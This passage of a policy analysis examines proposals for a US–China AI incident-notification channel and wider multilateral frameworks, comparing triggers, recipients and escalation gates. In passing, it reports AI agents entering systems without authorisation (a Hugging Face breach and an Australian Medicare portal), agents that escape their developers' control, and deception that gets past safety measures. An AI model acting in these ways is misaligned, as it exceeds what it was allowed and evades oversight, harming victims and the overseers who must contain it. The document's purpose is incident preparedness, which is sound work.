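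The companies also face more legal risk than they did in July. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he saw no malicious intent, but it was not clear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has insisted that developers are liable for what they build. The Australian government was still considering in October whether the Medicare break-in was illegal. It is weighing two measures for 2027: a dedicated AI safety agency and criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain violations.

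Thinkable Review supports such liability because it would make executives solve the problem without officials having to choose the technical remedy. The argument is persuasive for preventing break-ins but less so for disclosure, since prosecutors may use an employee's warning as evidence. This matters most when the victim has noticed nothing, as in the Medicare case. A law that punished concealment much more severely than a promptly reported accident would keep some of the pressure on developers while giving them a reason to warn victims.

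## The US–China AI incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents, five days after the American proposal became public. Two months after the agreement, they had not published any rules for using it. If the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026 had broken into a Chinese one instead, Washington would have had no line meant for warning Beijing about it. The crisis lines between the two countries' leaders and defence ministries predate modern AI, and Beijing has often left them unanswered.

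### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their experts should discuss AI risks, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, describes that meeting as a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The talks did not resume before Biden left office.

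When the two presidents met in Lima in November 2024, both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that the diplomats negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. That made the statement easy to agree on, but the statement gave officials no way to contact each other if an AI system failed.

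Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic's project to help others strengthen their defences grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. American officials worried about who else might obtain such a model, while Chinese officials faced a possible threat they could not examine. Xi was already calling for better risk warning and emergency response, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Karson and Koh.

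At Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two sides would meet, probably within four to eight weeks, to discuss a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The first session took place about 18 weeks after the summit.

### The September agreement

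On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads the trade talks, in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Bessent named uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups among the risks under discussion, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

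China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first AI dialogue between the two countries and said it took place within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). One side's delegation in Geneva had included technical experts, but public accounts of the New York session name only economic officials.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, suggests that a recent near miss prompted the agreement. It relays a CNN report of 18 September that an AI chatbot had led American military intelligence to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the intelligence and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter. The timing is weak evidence of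 a connection, because the two governments had promised an AI dialogue four months before CNN's report. But if the boarding had gone ahead, Washington would have urgently needed to explain that an AI error had caused it.

The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council, or cabinet, published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical AI passages from both versions.

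| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but neither the State Council nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported this agreement. For now the difference is only in wording, because American officials use the new term for AI in general. But a duty officer could take the term literally and fail to report an ordinary agent in a hospital network because it did not seem intelligent enough. A shared notification form should therefore state that "super intelligence" and "AI" mean the same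 thing.

Neither government's text settles any of the six design choices. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The lack of detail probably made agreement easier. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and a promise to communicate puts no limits on developers.

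### Waiting for the November exchange

Chinese officials said little about the plan in the following weeks. On 28 September the foreign ministry said that it was willing to keep talking to Washington about AI, but that the UN should be the main channel for governing it (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, the ministry's spokeswoman told the reporter to ask the "competent department" but did not name it. An American official trying to report an incident that week might not have known which department to contact either.

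Bessent gave slightly more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

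Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel, but this omission means little by itself because the account has only one sentence on AI and also covers trade, drugs, fraud and Taiwan. The White House had not published its own account by the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

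Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had also agreed that a human must always be involved in launching a major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so Chinese leaders may not have told their officers the same thing.

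UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the promised exchange would take place on 27 November, again within the trade consultations. In a 24 November opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri said only that the exchange was due that month, and wanted the two sides to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. As of 25 November the exchange had not taken place, and neither government had published what would trigger use of the channel, which office would host it or what procedure it would follow. If the exchange produced no rules, Trump and Xi could return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

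The US–China Board of Trade was moving faster than the AI channel. The two presidents had agreed on the board in May, and its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. China's commerce ministry publicly described the meeting the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Farm trade is an easier subject than AI incidents, and George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that the two sides might want to start with something that produces results and builds trust (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

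The two militaries' working group on crisis communication also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their annual talks under the maritime agreement took place in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). So the delay over AI was not part of a general freeze. The AI officials may have had more to work out, since military and farm negotiators already had agendas and counterparts from earlier years.

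### Designs on offer

The most detailed published plan for a notification channel comes from Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They would limit the channel to discrete events in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. One example is the theft and uncontrolled spread of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A model that slowly gets worse would not qualify, because officials can deal with it through ordinary meetings.

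Notification would be voluntary, and messages would contain technical facts but no attribution or intelligence. Karson and Koh want governments to use other channels for clearly hostile incidents that they attribute to a state. This would keep many accusations out of the incident channel. But the officials in the hospital case do not yet know whether a state sent the agent, so the exclusion would defeat the channel's purpose unless both sides treated unexplained incidents as eligible.

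In the United States, the State Department could lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that has testing agreements with the main American developers. The department already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction link with Moscow. In China, the foreign ministry could lead with help from the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead itself. Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political shocks are more likely to disrupt military ones. The two governments have instead given the AI talks to economic officials, who are also civilians but lack the technical staff and a duty desk for emergencies.

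The plan also has three tiers that determine when and how each side uses the channel, but the published preview does not define them. The preview draws on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, so the tiers may range from routine exchanges to live coordination. The plan depends on regular use of the channel, because the staff would otherwise first meet during an emergency.

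Godek and Elmgren, from the same institute, propose a standing dialogue on risks and incidents, with notification as one of its four functions. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both the civilian and military sides. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as drones. This design provides better for what follows a notification, because the two sides would meet to discuss what went wrong. However, they could also disagree on more topics before the first warning can go out.

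Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Lawfare), would rely more on existing equipment. The two governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on the old ones. He also proposes an agreement modelled on the Soviet–American accord of 1971, with advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that the drone's actions are unintended. Adding AI incidents to an existing line would be quick and might be enough for this scenario. Advance notice of training runs looks much less realistic now, because it would reveal each side's plans to a competitor.

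Ruhl concedes that China has ignored crisis lines before, but he sees this as a reason to build a habit of using them. He cites the defence link's reported use in 2020, when General Mark Milley assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning a surprise attack. The example shows that the two militaries can reassure each other, though Milley was addressing China's fears rather than reporting an American failure.

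MacCarthy and Schonander, writing in July, expected much less. They proposed regular meetings at which technical experts would compare ways of testing models and reducing risks, without either side making concessions. They thought analyst Paul Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious for the next phase. The September agreement went further on crisis communication than they expected, but it contains no red lines, so they were at least partly right. Their plan has room for simple notification, because they suggest that the two sides commit to contacting each other between meetings if something urgent happens.

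| Design choice | Notification channel (Karson and Koh) | Standing dialogue (Godek and Elmgren) | Hotline (Ruhl) | Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | For the dialogue to agree | AI accidents; planned training runs and military deployments | An "extraordinary or urgent development" |
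| Deadline | None fixed | For the dialogue to agree | None fixed | None |
| Content | Technical facts in a standard form | Shared definitions and categories | What happened and whether it was intended | Mainly testing and safety methods |
| Recipient | Civilian diplomatic and technical agencies | Civilian and military subgroups | Leaders or militaries, or a new line | Technical experts in government |
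| Confidentiality | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| What follows | No enforceable duties | Joint consultation and review | Not specified | Updates at regular meetings |

Confidentiality is the main gap in all four designs. Triolo told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. A sender will want to know whether the other side may pass a message to its intelligence services or AI companies.

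The idea has Chinese support. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that the mechanism only requires the two sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other. He recommended designated points of contact, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures, which would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. His recommendations closely match what the American researchers want. Bessent's November description, which included direct alerts and an exchange of testing methods, resembles the notification channel combined with the Brookings plan.

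### Why two parties

Karson and Koh argue for a two-party channel because the United States and China lead in frontier AI, and because fewer parties mean easier coordination and fewer competing agendas. Many of the incidents that could cause a crisis between major powers would therefore involve an American or Chinese developer, which one of the two governments could contact directly. Each government would also have to trust only one other government with an embarrassing message. In a larger group, a third state might leak the message or use it in a dispute of its own.

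A small channel also requires little of governments that do not want to regulate AI. Trump opposes international AI rules, and Beijing has objected to measures that might stop it from catching up. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. If so, pursuing a more ambitious design could leave them with no channel at all.

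The speed of the September agreement is weaker evidence for two-party arrangements than it looks, because in five days the United States and China agreed only that a channel should exist. Governments took about five months to write the nuclear notification convention, but it included a trigger for notification, a list of what to report and a network of contact points. A fairer comparison is the 1963 hotline, which opened less than nine months after the United States proposed it. To match that, the AI channel would have to open by about June 2027.

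### What would start a call

Officials and analysts have suggested several triggers since September. The table applies four of them to the hospital case, a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal but in the other country, and the cargo ship incident as CNN described it.

| Proposed trigger | Hospital records offline | Statistics portal, no known harm | AI misreads a ship's cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
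| Threat to national security (Bessent) | Probably, if the sender agrees that it is one | Doubtful | Arguably |
| Agent gains unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan, Brookings) | Yes | No | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | Probably | No | Doubtful |

Bessent's version gives the sender the most freedom. Huxiu asks who would decide whether an incident is a serious threat, and suggests that Beijing fears a definition set by one side. That fear is reasonable, because Washington could consider an American developer's escaped agent harmless but demand an immediate explanation for a Chinese one.

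States need not delay opening a line until they have defined emergencies. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963 and agreed on definitions in 1971. But the Moscow hotline carried messages between leaders, who could decide for themselves what counted as an emergency, and a duty officer at an AI channel needs clearer instructions. Triolo's trigger provides them because a developer can usually tell whether its agent entered a system without permission, even before anyone has measured the harm.

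It could also produce too many calls. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about what it found in its old records, and few of those cases would justify an urgent call to Beijing. The two governments could require an immediate message if the agent is still active or has entered a hospital, a power network or a government system, and leave the rest for a regular meeting. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the most serious incidents, those affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, should quickly reach both leaders.

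None of the four triggers clearly covers the cargo ship incident. A government is also unlikely to volunteer that its forces nearly boarded a rival's vessel because of a chatbot's mistake. It would have more reason to call if the aircraft were already close enough for the Chinese crew to see them.

### A line without information

A trigger is little use if the sending government never hears about the incident. Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. 李 and 赫德林 argue in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, a Singapore newspaper article, that companies in the two countries do not currently supply the information the line needs, which makes reporting a more urgent problem than either government's willingness to use the line.

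No American federal law explicitly requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and two bills that would have changed this have stalled in Congress. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that commits them to identifying and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadline. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on a reporting mechanism but cannot enforce one itself. China's one-hour reporting rule mainly covers attacks on Chinese networks, so it would help Beijing more when China is the victim than when it needs to warn the United States about an incident.

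Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway because it will take time and AI risks are growing quickly. They are probably right, partly because the two governments could also use the channel to ask each other questions. If a Chinese hospital traced an intrusion to a server in California, Beijing could ask Washington about it, and CAISI could call the main developers the same morning. An early question could save time, since OpenAI needed only a day to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack once it began investigating.

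A government can ask only about an incident that the victim has noticed, however, and asking reveals that somebody has got into the victim's systems, so company reporting is still necessary. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the private sector was a key missing element of the plan. Of the four designs, only the standing dialogue includes company representatives.

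### States outside the channel

The known victims of the 2026 break-ins included an Australian agency and an American company, and AI agents attacked Taiwan in a separate incident. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have reached Australia, and neither government would have a duty to pass a warning on to a third country. Incidents in Taiwan would be especially awkward to discuss on the channel because Beijing considers the island part of China.

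Supporters reply that the channel can grow. Karson and Koh want it to allow more participants later, and MacCarthy and Schonander imagine the technical exchange becoming a network of specialised regulators from many countries. Neither pair explains why the US and China would open a private channel to others once it worked for them. More modestly, each government could promise to use its existing contacts to warn any third state it learns is in danger. This would suit American allies better than countries close to neither power, which would still need a wider system like the one China says it wants at the UN.

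### Copying, chips and leverage

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The agencies said the firms used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. They said the Chinese government probably knew about it, and Beijing called the accusation groundless, The Straits Times reports. The talks went ahead, so both governments kept the dispute separate from the AI dialogue at least once.

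The accusations make useful messages harder to write, though. An American developer will not want its government to describe exactly how an agent escaped if the details may reach companies it suspects of copying its models. Beijing could treat a warning about stolen models as another accusation. Under Karson and Koh's rules, the channel would cover theft by criminals but leave out copying that Washington attributes to the Chinese state. That is practical, but the two sides may disagree about which category a case belongs in.

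Another dispute began on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

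MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chip controls out of the AI talks, and the American trade representative said before the September agreement that they were not on the agenda. But the same people handle both subjects. Bessent leads the AI dialogue, and his Treasury Department directed and wrote the November rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He Lifeng leads both the trade consultations and the Chinese side of the AI dialogue. Officials this senior can get decisions made quickly, but they can also easily trade progress on one subject for concessions on the other.

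American critics worry that China will demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral mechanisms. Karson and Koh reply that neither side has a reason to use the channel as leverage if both believe it protects them. Events in November give this some support. Xi called for closer coordination on AI three days after the chip rule, and Beijing had not publicly cancelled the next exchange by 24 November. But China was also trying to prevent further export controls and protect a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, so its restraint may have had little to do with AI incidents.

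Beijing also has reason to doubt that the two sides want the same thing from the talks. On 20 November Trump said the two countries could build AI safeguards together, but that he would keep the chip restrictions and that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Chinese officials who share this reading may still want warnings about dangerous agents, since those would protect China too, but they would have less reason to send warnings that reveal how far their own developers have got.

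The channel would be less vulnerable to trade disputes if its daily work were moved out of the trade talks. Bessent and He Lifeng could agree on the rules, then have technical agencies run it around the clock. Either president could still order the staff to ignore a call, but a breakdown in the tariff negotiations would no longer close the channel by default.

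## Proposals for a standing multilateral AI framework

A channel between Washington and Beijing would leave Australia and most other countries to get warnings by other means. Two research proposals from spring 2026 set out parts of a wider system. One, by Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, covers how governments could adopt shared rules quickly. The other, by researchers at the non-profits Arcadia Impact and The Future Society, covers which incidents should trigger an international response.

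### Drafting before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues expect the United States and China to refuse binding AI rules until a crisis makes refusal too damaging. They want diplomats to draft agreements now, so that governments can adopt them quickly when one comes. Each draft would set out its scope, main obligations, vocabulary and methods of implementation. It would be modular, so governments could adopt only the parts that suit the crisis, and it would use existing enforcement bodies where possible. Governments would leave the most contested questions (enforcement, who pays, and how far the rules limit sovereignty) until they approve the text and bring it into force.

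Officials could then settle technical wording while their governments still disagree about the politics. But a draft isn't binding, so A would still have no duty to tell B anything about the first serious incident. The draft would mainly help with the next one.

Postponing the hardest questions can hold up a treaty, as the Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex has done. A draft AI agreement would have a better chance if governments could bring only a duty to notify into force without first agreeing on enforcement, as they did with the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

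Wilkinson and colleagues also propose that existing organisations write protocols they can activate under their present mandates, without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write a protocol for cross-border AI incidents. Crossing "red lines" that governments had agreed on beforehand would activate some of these protocols. For example, using AI to design a biological weapon would trigger threat reporting.

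These protocols could help in the first incident, but only within each body's mandate. The Financial Stability Board has no role in a hospital outage. The UN office could publish a form and staff a desk, but it could not make A or its developer send anything. Governments have not agreed on the red lines, and negotiating them would reopen the argument about triggers.

Wilkinson and colleagues studied past crises in finance, cybersecurity and public health. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers alike, the field has respected experts, and institutions already exist. COVID-19 did not meet these conditions, partly because governments argued over its origin and blamed each other. An AI incident between rivals could easily lead to the same kind of dispute. If B believes that A's intelligence service attacked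 its hospitals, it is unlikely to adopt a joint text with A that month. The plan therefore suits an obvious accident better than an event that looks like an attack.

### Eight gates

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* assesses each incident with eight questions in a fixed order. The result is escalation, which calls for a coordinated international response; an alert, which provides information or support; or no action. The questions leave out intent because responders can rarely determine it in the first hours. The last column of the table applies the questions to the original hospital case, in which A's agent harms only B.

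| Gate | Question | What the answer does | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | A confident "no" ends the process; a doubtful case stays in | Yes |
| 2 | Is the incident in scope? | In principle, no field is excluded | Yes |
| 3 | Has AI given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Are the weights of a dangerous model stolen and not contained? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop the system? | Any "yes" escalates at once | Only if the developer cannot confirm that it can stop the agent |
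| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with another from the past 30 to 90 days? | "Yes" means assessing them together | Perhaps, if the same developer's agents have escaped before |
| 5a | Does the harm fall into one of ten categories? | "Yes" leads to 5b, "no" to 6 | Yes |
| 5b | Is any harm severe or catastrophic, the top two of five levels? | "Yes" escalates | Depends on what happens to patients |
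| 6 | Has harm occurred in two or more jurisdictions, or is it spreading across borders? | Harm in two escalates; spreading harm escalates or leads to an alert | No, if the agent has stopped |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? | "Yes" escalates | Probably not |
| 8 | Was there a near miss that could have been severe and could recur elsewhere? | "Yes" leads to an alert, "no" to no action | Possibly |

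Gate 3 works like the list of four diseases in the outbreak rules, where one case is enough. It would apply to the hospital agent while the agent was still out of control. Once the agent had stopped, the case might produce only an alert or nothing, because gate 6 counts the countries that suffered harm and ignores the country where the incident began. B would still badly need an explanation from A. The researchers recommend agreeing on routes for incidents that one jurisdiction causes and another detects, but none of their gates tests for such incidents.

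They tested the gates on ten documented incidents.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalated (5) | Espionage by Chinese-linked hackers using Anthropic's Claude; mass sexualised deepfakes from xAI's Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; the poisoning of AI training data with Russian disinformation |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
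| Discarded (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; the Israeli military's AI targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a school shooting in Canada |

The researchers' most useful finding concerns early warnings. When a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but can't see how the weights are used, and the eventual victims don't know about the theft. If a law requires reports only after harm is confirmed, as California's does for stolen weights, they will usually come after the best chance to prevent the harm has passed. The researchers would escalate a warning without confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage.

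This argument is convincing, but it rests on an analysis of who can see what. The ten cases add little support because none involved stolen weights. The ricin plot comes closest to testing gate 3. The researchers discarded it because nobody had confirmed that the suspect used AI, but found that a hypothetical version with confirmed AI help would escalate at once.

The test also exposed problems in the framework. Gate 2 is meant to exclude nothing, yet the researchers discarded the Israeli targeting systems because they were military. They cite the Canadian shooting as a case where a warning led to no action, but gate 1 excludes it because the AI system had not caused the attack. They also give conflicting accounts of whether the deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated because of their severity or because they crossed borders. Governments applying the same gates under pressure would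 probably disagree at least as often.

Ten cases are too few to show how often the gates would raise false alarms or miss something important. The researchers chose the cases to cover different kinds of risk and judged the results themselves. The training-data operation was also part of the influence campaign, so two of the five escalations overlap. The researchers accept that other assessors might reach different conclusions, and recommend exercises with governments and developers.

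Even a reliable set of gates is useful only if somebody submits incidents to it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. The experts noted that incidents were still coming to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, and identified disagreements over whether an "incident" should include near misses, deliberate misuse and gradual social harm. The eight gates cover all three, so a government with a narrower definition might never submit cases that fall outside it.

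### Who could run it

Four international bodies could in theory receive or pass on AI incident notifications, but none is known to have that job.

| Body | Members | Main work | Notification role |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts acting in a personal capacity | Annual assessment of research | None in its founding resolution |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN member states, with companies and civil society taking part | Discussion of policy | None in its founding resolution |
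| International network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members in 2024, including the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China | Joint testing and research | None publicly described |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories by late November 2026, including China, Russia and Indonesia | Cooperation on technology and policy | None among its reported tasks |

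The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel could study a serious incident afterwards, and Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that it might audit how well governments had tried to prevent one. But the panel writes annual assessments, so it is badly suited to issuing warnings overnight. The dialogue has the widest membership, so it is a natural place to discuss a shared reporting form or definition of an incident. In 2024 a UN advisory group proposed that governments use such a dialogue to share serious incidents voluntarily. This would help governments learn from incidents, but the information would arrive too late to help a victim.

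The safety institutes have the technical staff that the UN bodies lack, and some have agreements with leading developers. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal roles in a crisis. Those in A and its allies could then compare evidence quickly, but B would still be outside the network.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had no G7 or EU members among its founding signatories, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out. Twenty-nine countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Iran joined in August. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian news article, puts the total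 at 38 signatories and says the agreement takes effect on 26 November. It gives the same date for Russia's decree approving the agreement, so one of the two dates may be wrong.

WAICO's tasks include exchanging experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and spreading AI in industry and medicine, according to Klerk.ru. With this remit, WAICO could later add an incident desk. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran instead proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

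### Beijing, Washington and the countries in between

China wants multilateral AI governance and a large role in shaping it. At the opening of the World AI Conference in July, Xi called for a "just and equitable" global system and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, which The Business Times interprets as a rebuke to Washington. Before the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China's ambassador to Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China founded and hosts WAICO, so it gave up little by making the invitation.

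On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of APEC's senior officials, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, focused on safe deployment and responsible use (AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026)). Two days later Trump told the leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The two statements are compatible only if the consensus covered aims and not common rules.

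What the middle powers want is less clear. Many have joined Beijing's organisation, but membership does not show that they support a duty to report incidents. At the first summit, Iran's representatives called for affordable access to models and computing power and criticised technology restrictions. Wilkinson and colleagues find that middle powers have become less willing to pursue strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier technology. This is consistent with Schwab and colleagues' survey, which found that most reporting provisions had no stated penalty. These governments might find notification more attractive if it came with technical help, just as countries that reported meningitis outbreaks received help through the vaccine scheme.

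Supporters of a narrow framework try to get round American opposition by arguing that notification is not regulation. A version of this appears in GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes. It describes incident reporting, testing before release and a shared list of extreme risks as practical instruments that governments can connect without creating a central regulator. Its suggested definition of a critical incident covers six kinds of event:

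- theft of model weights;
- autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm;
- failure of biological safeguards;
- deception that gets past safety measures;
- behaviour outside intended limits;
- serious loss of control.

Washington's conduct gives the argument some support. Trump agreed to an incident channel with China in September and still rejected global regulation in November. Notification puts no limits on developers, but the government sending the notice needs information from them. A law that forces them to provide it is regulation, even if it is national and the duty is light. Voluntary reporting would avoid the objection but leave gaps wherever a company chose not to report. Washington has also opposed bodies with no regulatory power. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the members of the UN panel, which only assesses research.

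The GCSP article weakens its case by proposing a reporting window of about 72 hours. An AI agent can do its damage long before then. The article says the window matches practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health, but the nuclear convention has no such window, and the 72 hours in the outbreak rules include time to assess the disease. The article also claims that these industries did not wait for international treaties, but the voluntary nuclear guidelines failed at Chernobyl.

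| Design choice | Chatham House drafts and protocols | Eight gates | GCSP article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Red lines for governments to agree | Eight questions, with three grounds for immediate escalation | Six kinds of critical incident |
| Deadline | None fixed | None fixed | About 72 hours |
| Content | Not specified | Not specified, though the answers could form a message | Not specified |
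| Recipient | Existing institutions, with back-channels for urgent contact | Not specified | Not specified |
| Confidentiality | Anonymous or combined data where companies compete | Not specified | Not specified |
| What follows | Expert response teams and joint investigation | International response or alert | Investigation and repair |

None of these designs is complete enough to run an emergency system. The eight gates have the most detailed trigger but set no deadline and name no recipient. Chatham House names possible recipients and leaves the trigger to later talks.

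### Stolen weights and three hospitals

A worked example can show what difference a complete framework might make. The developer is in A. Criminals steal one of its models and use it against hospitals in B, which is A's rival, in C, which is A's ally, and in D, which belongs to neither bloc. All the times below are invented for illustration and rest on these assumptions:

- The criminals copy the weights at hour 0 and have servers ready to run the model, which is skilled at hacking. The developer confirms the theft at hour 8 but cannot find the copy.
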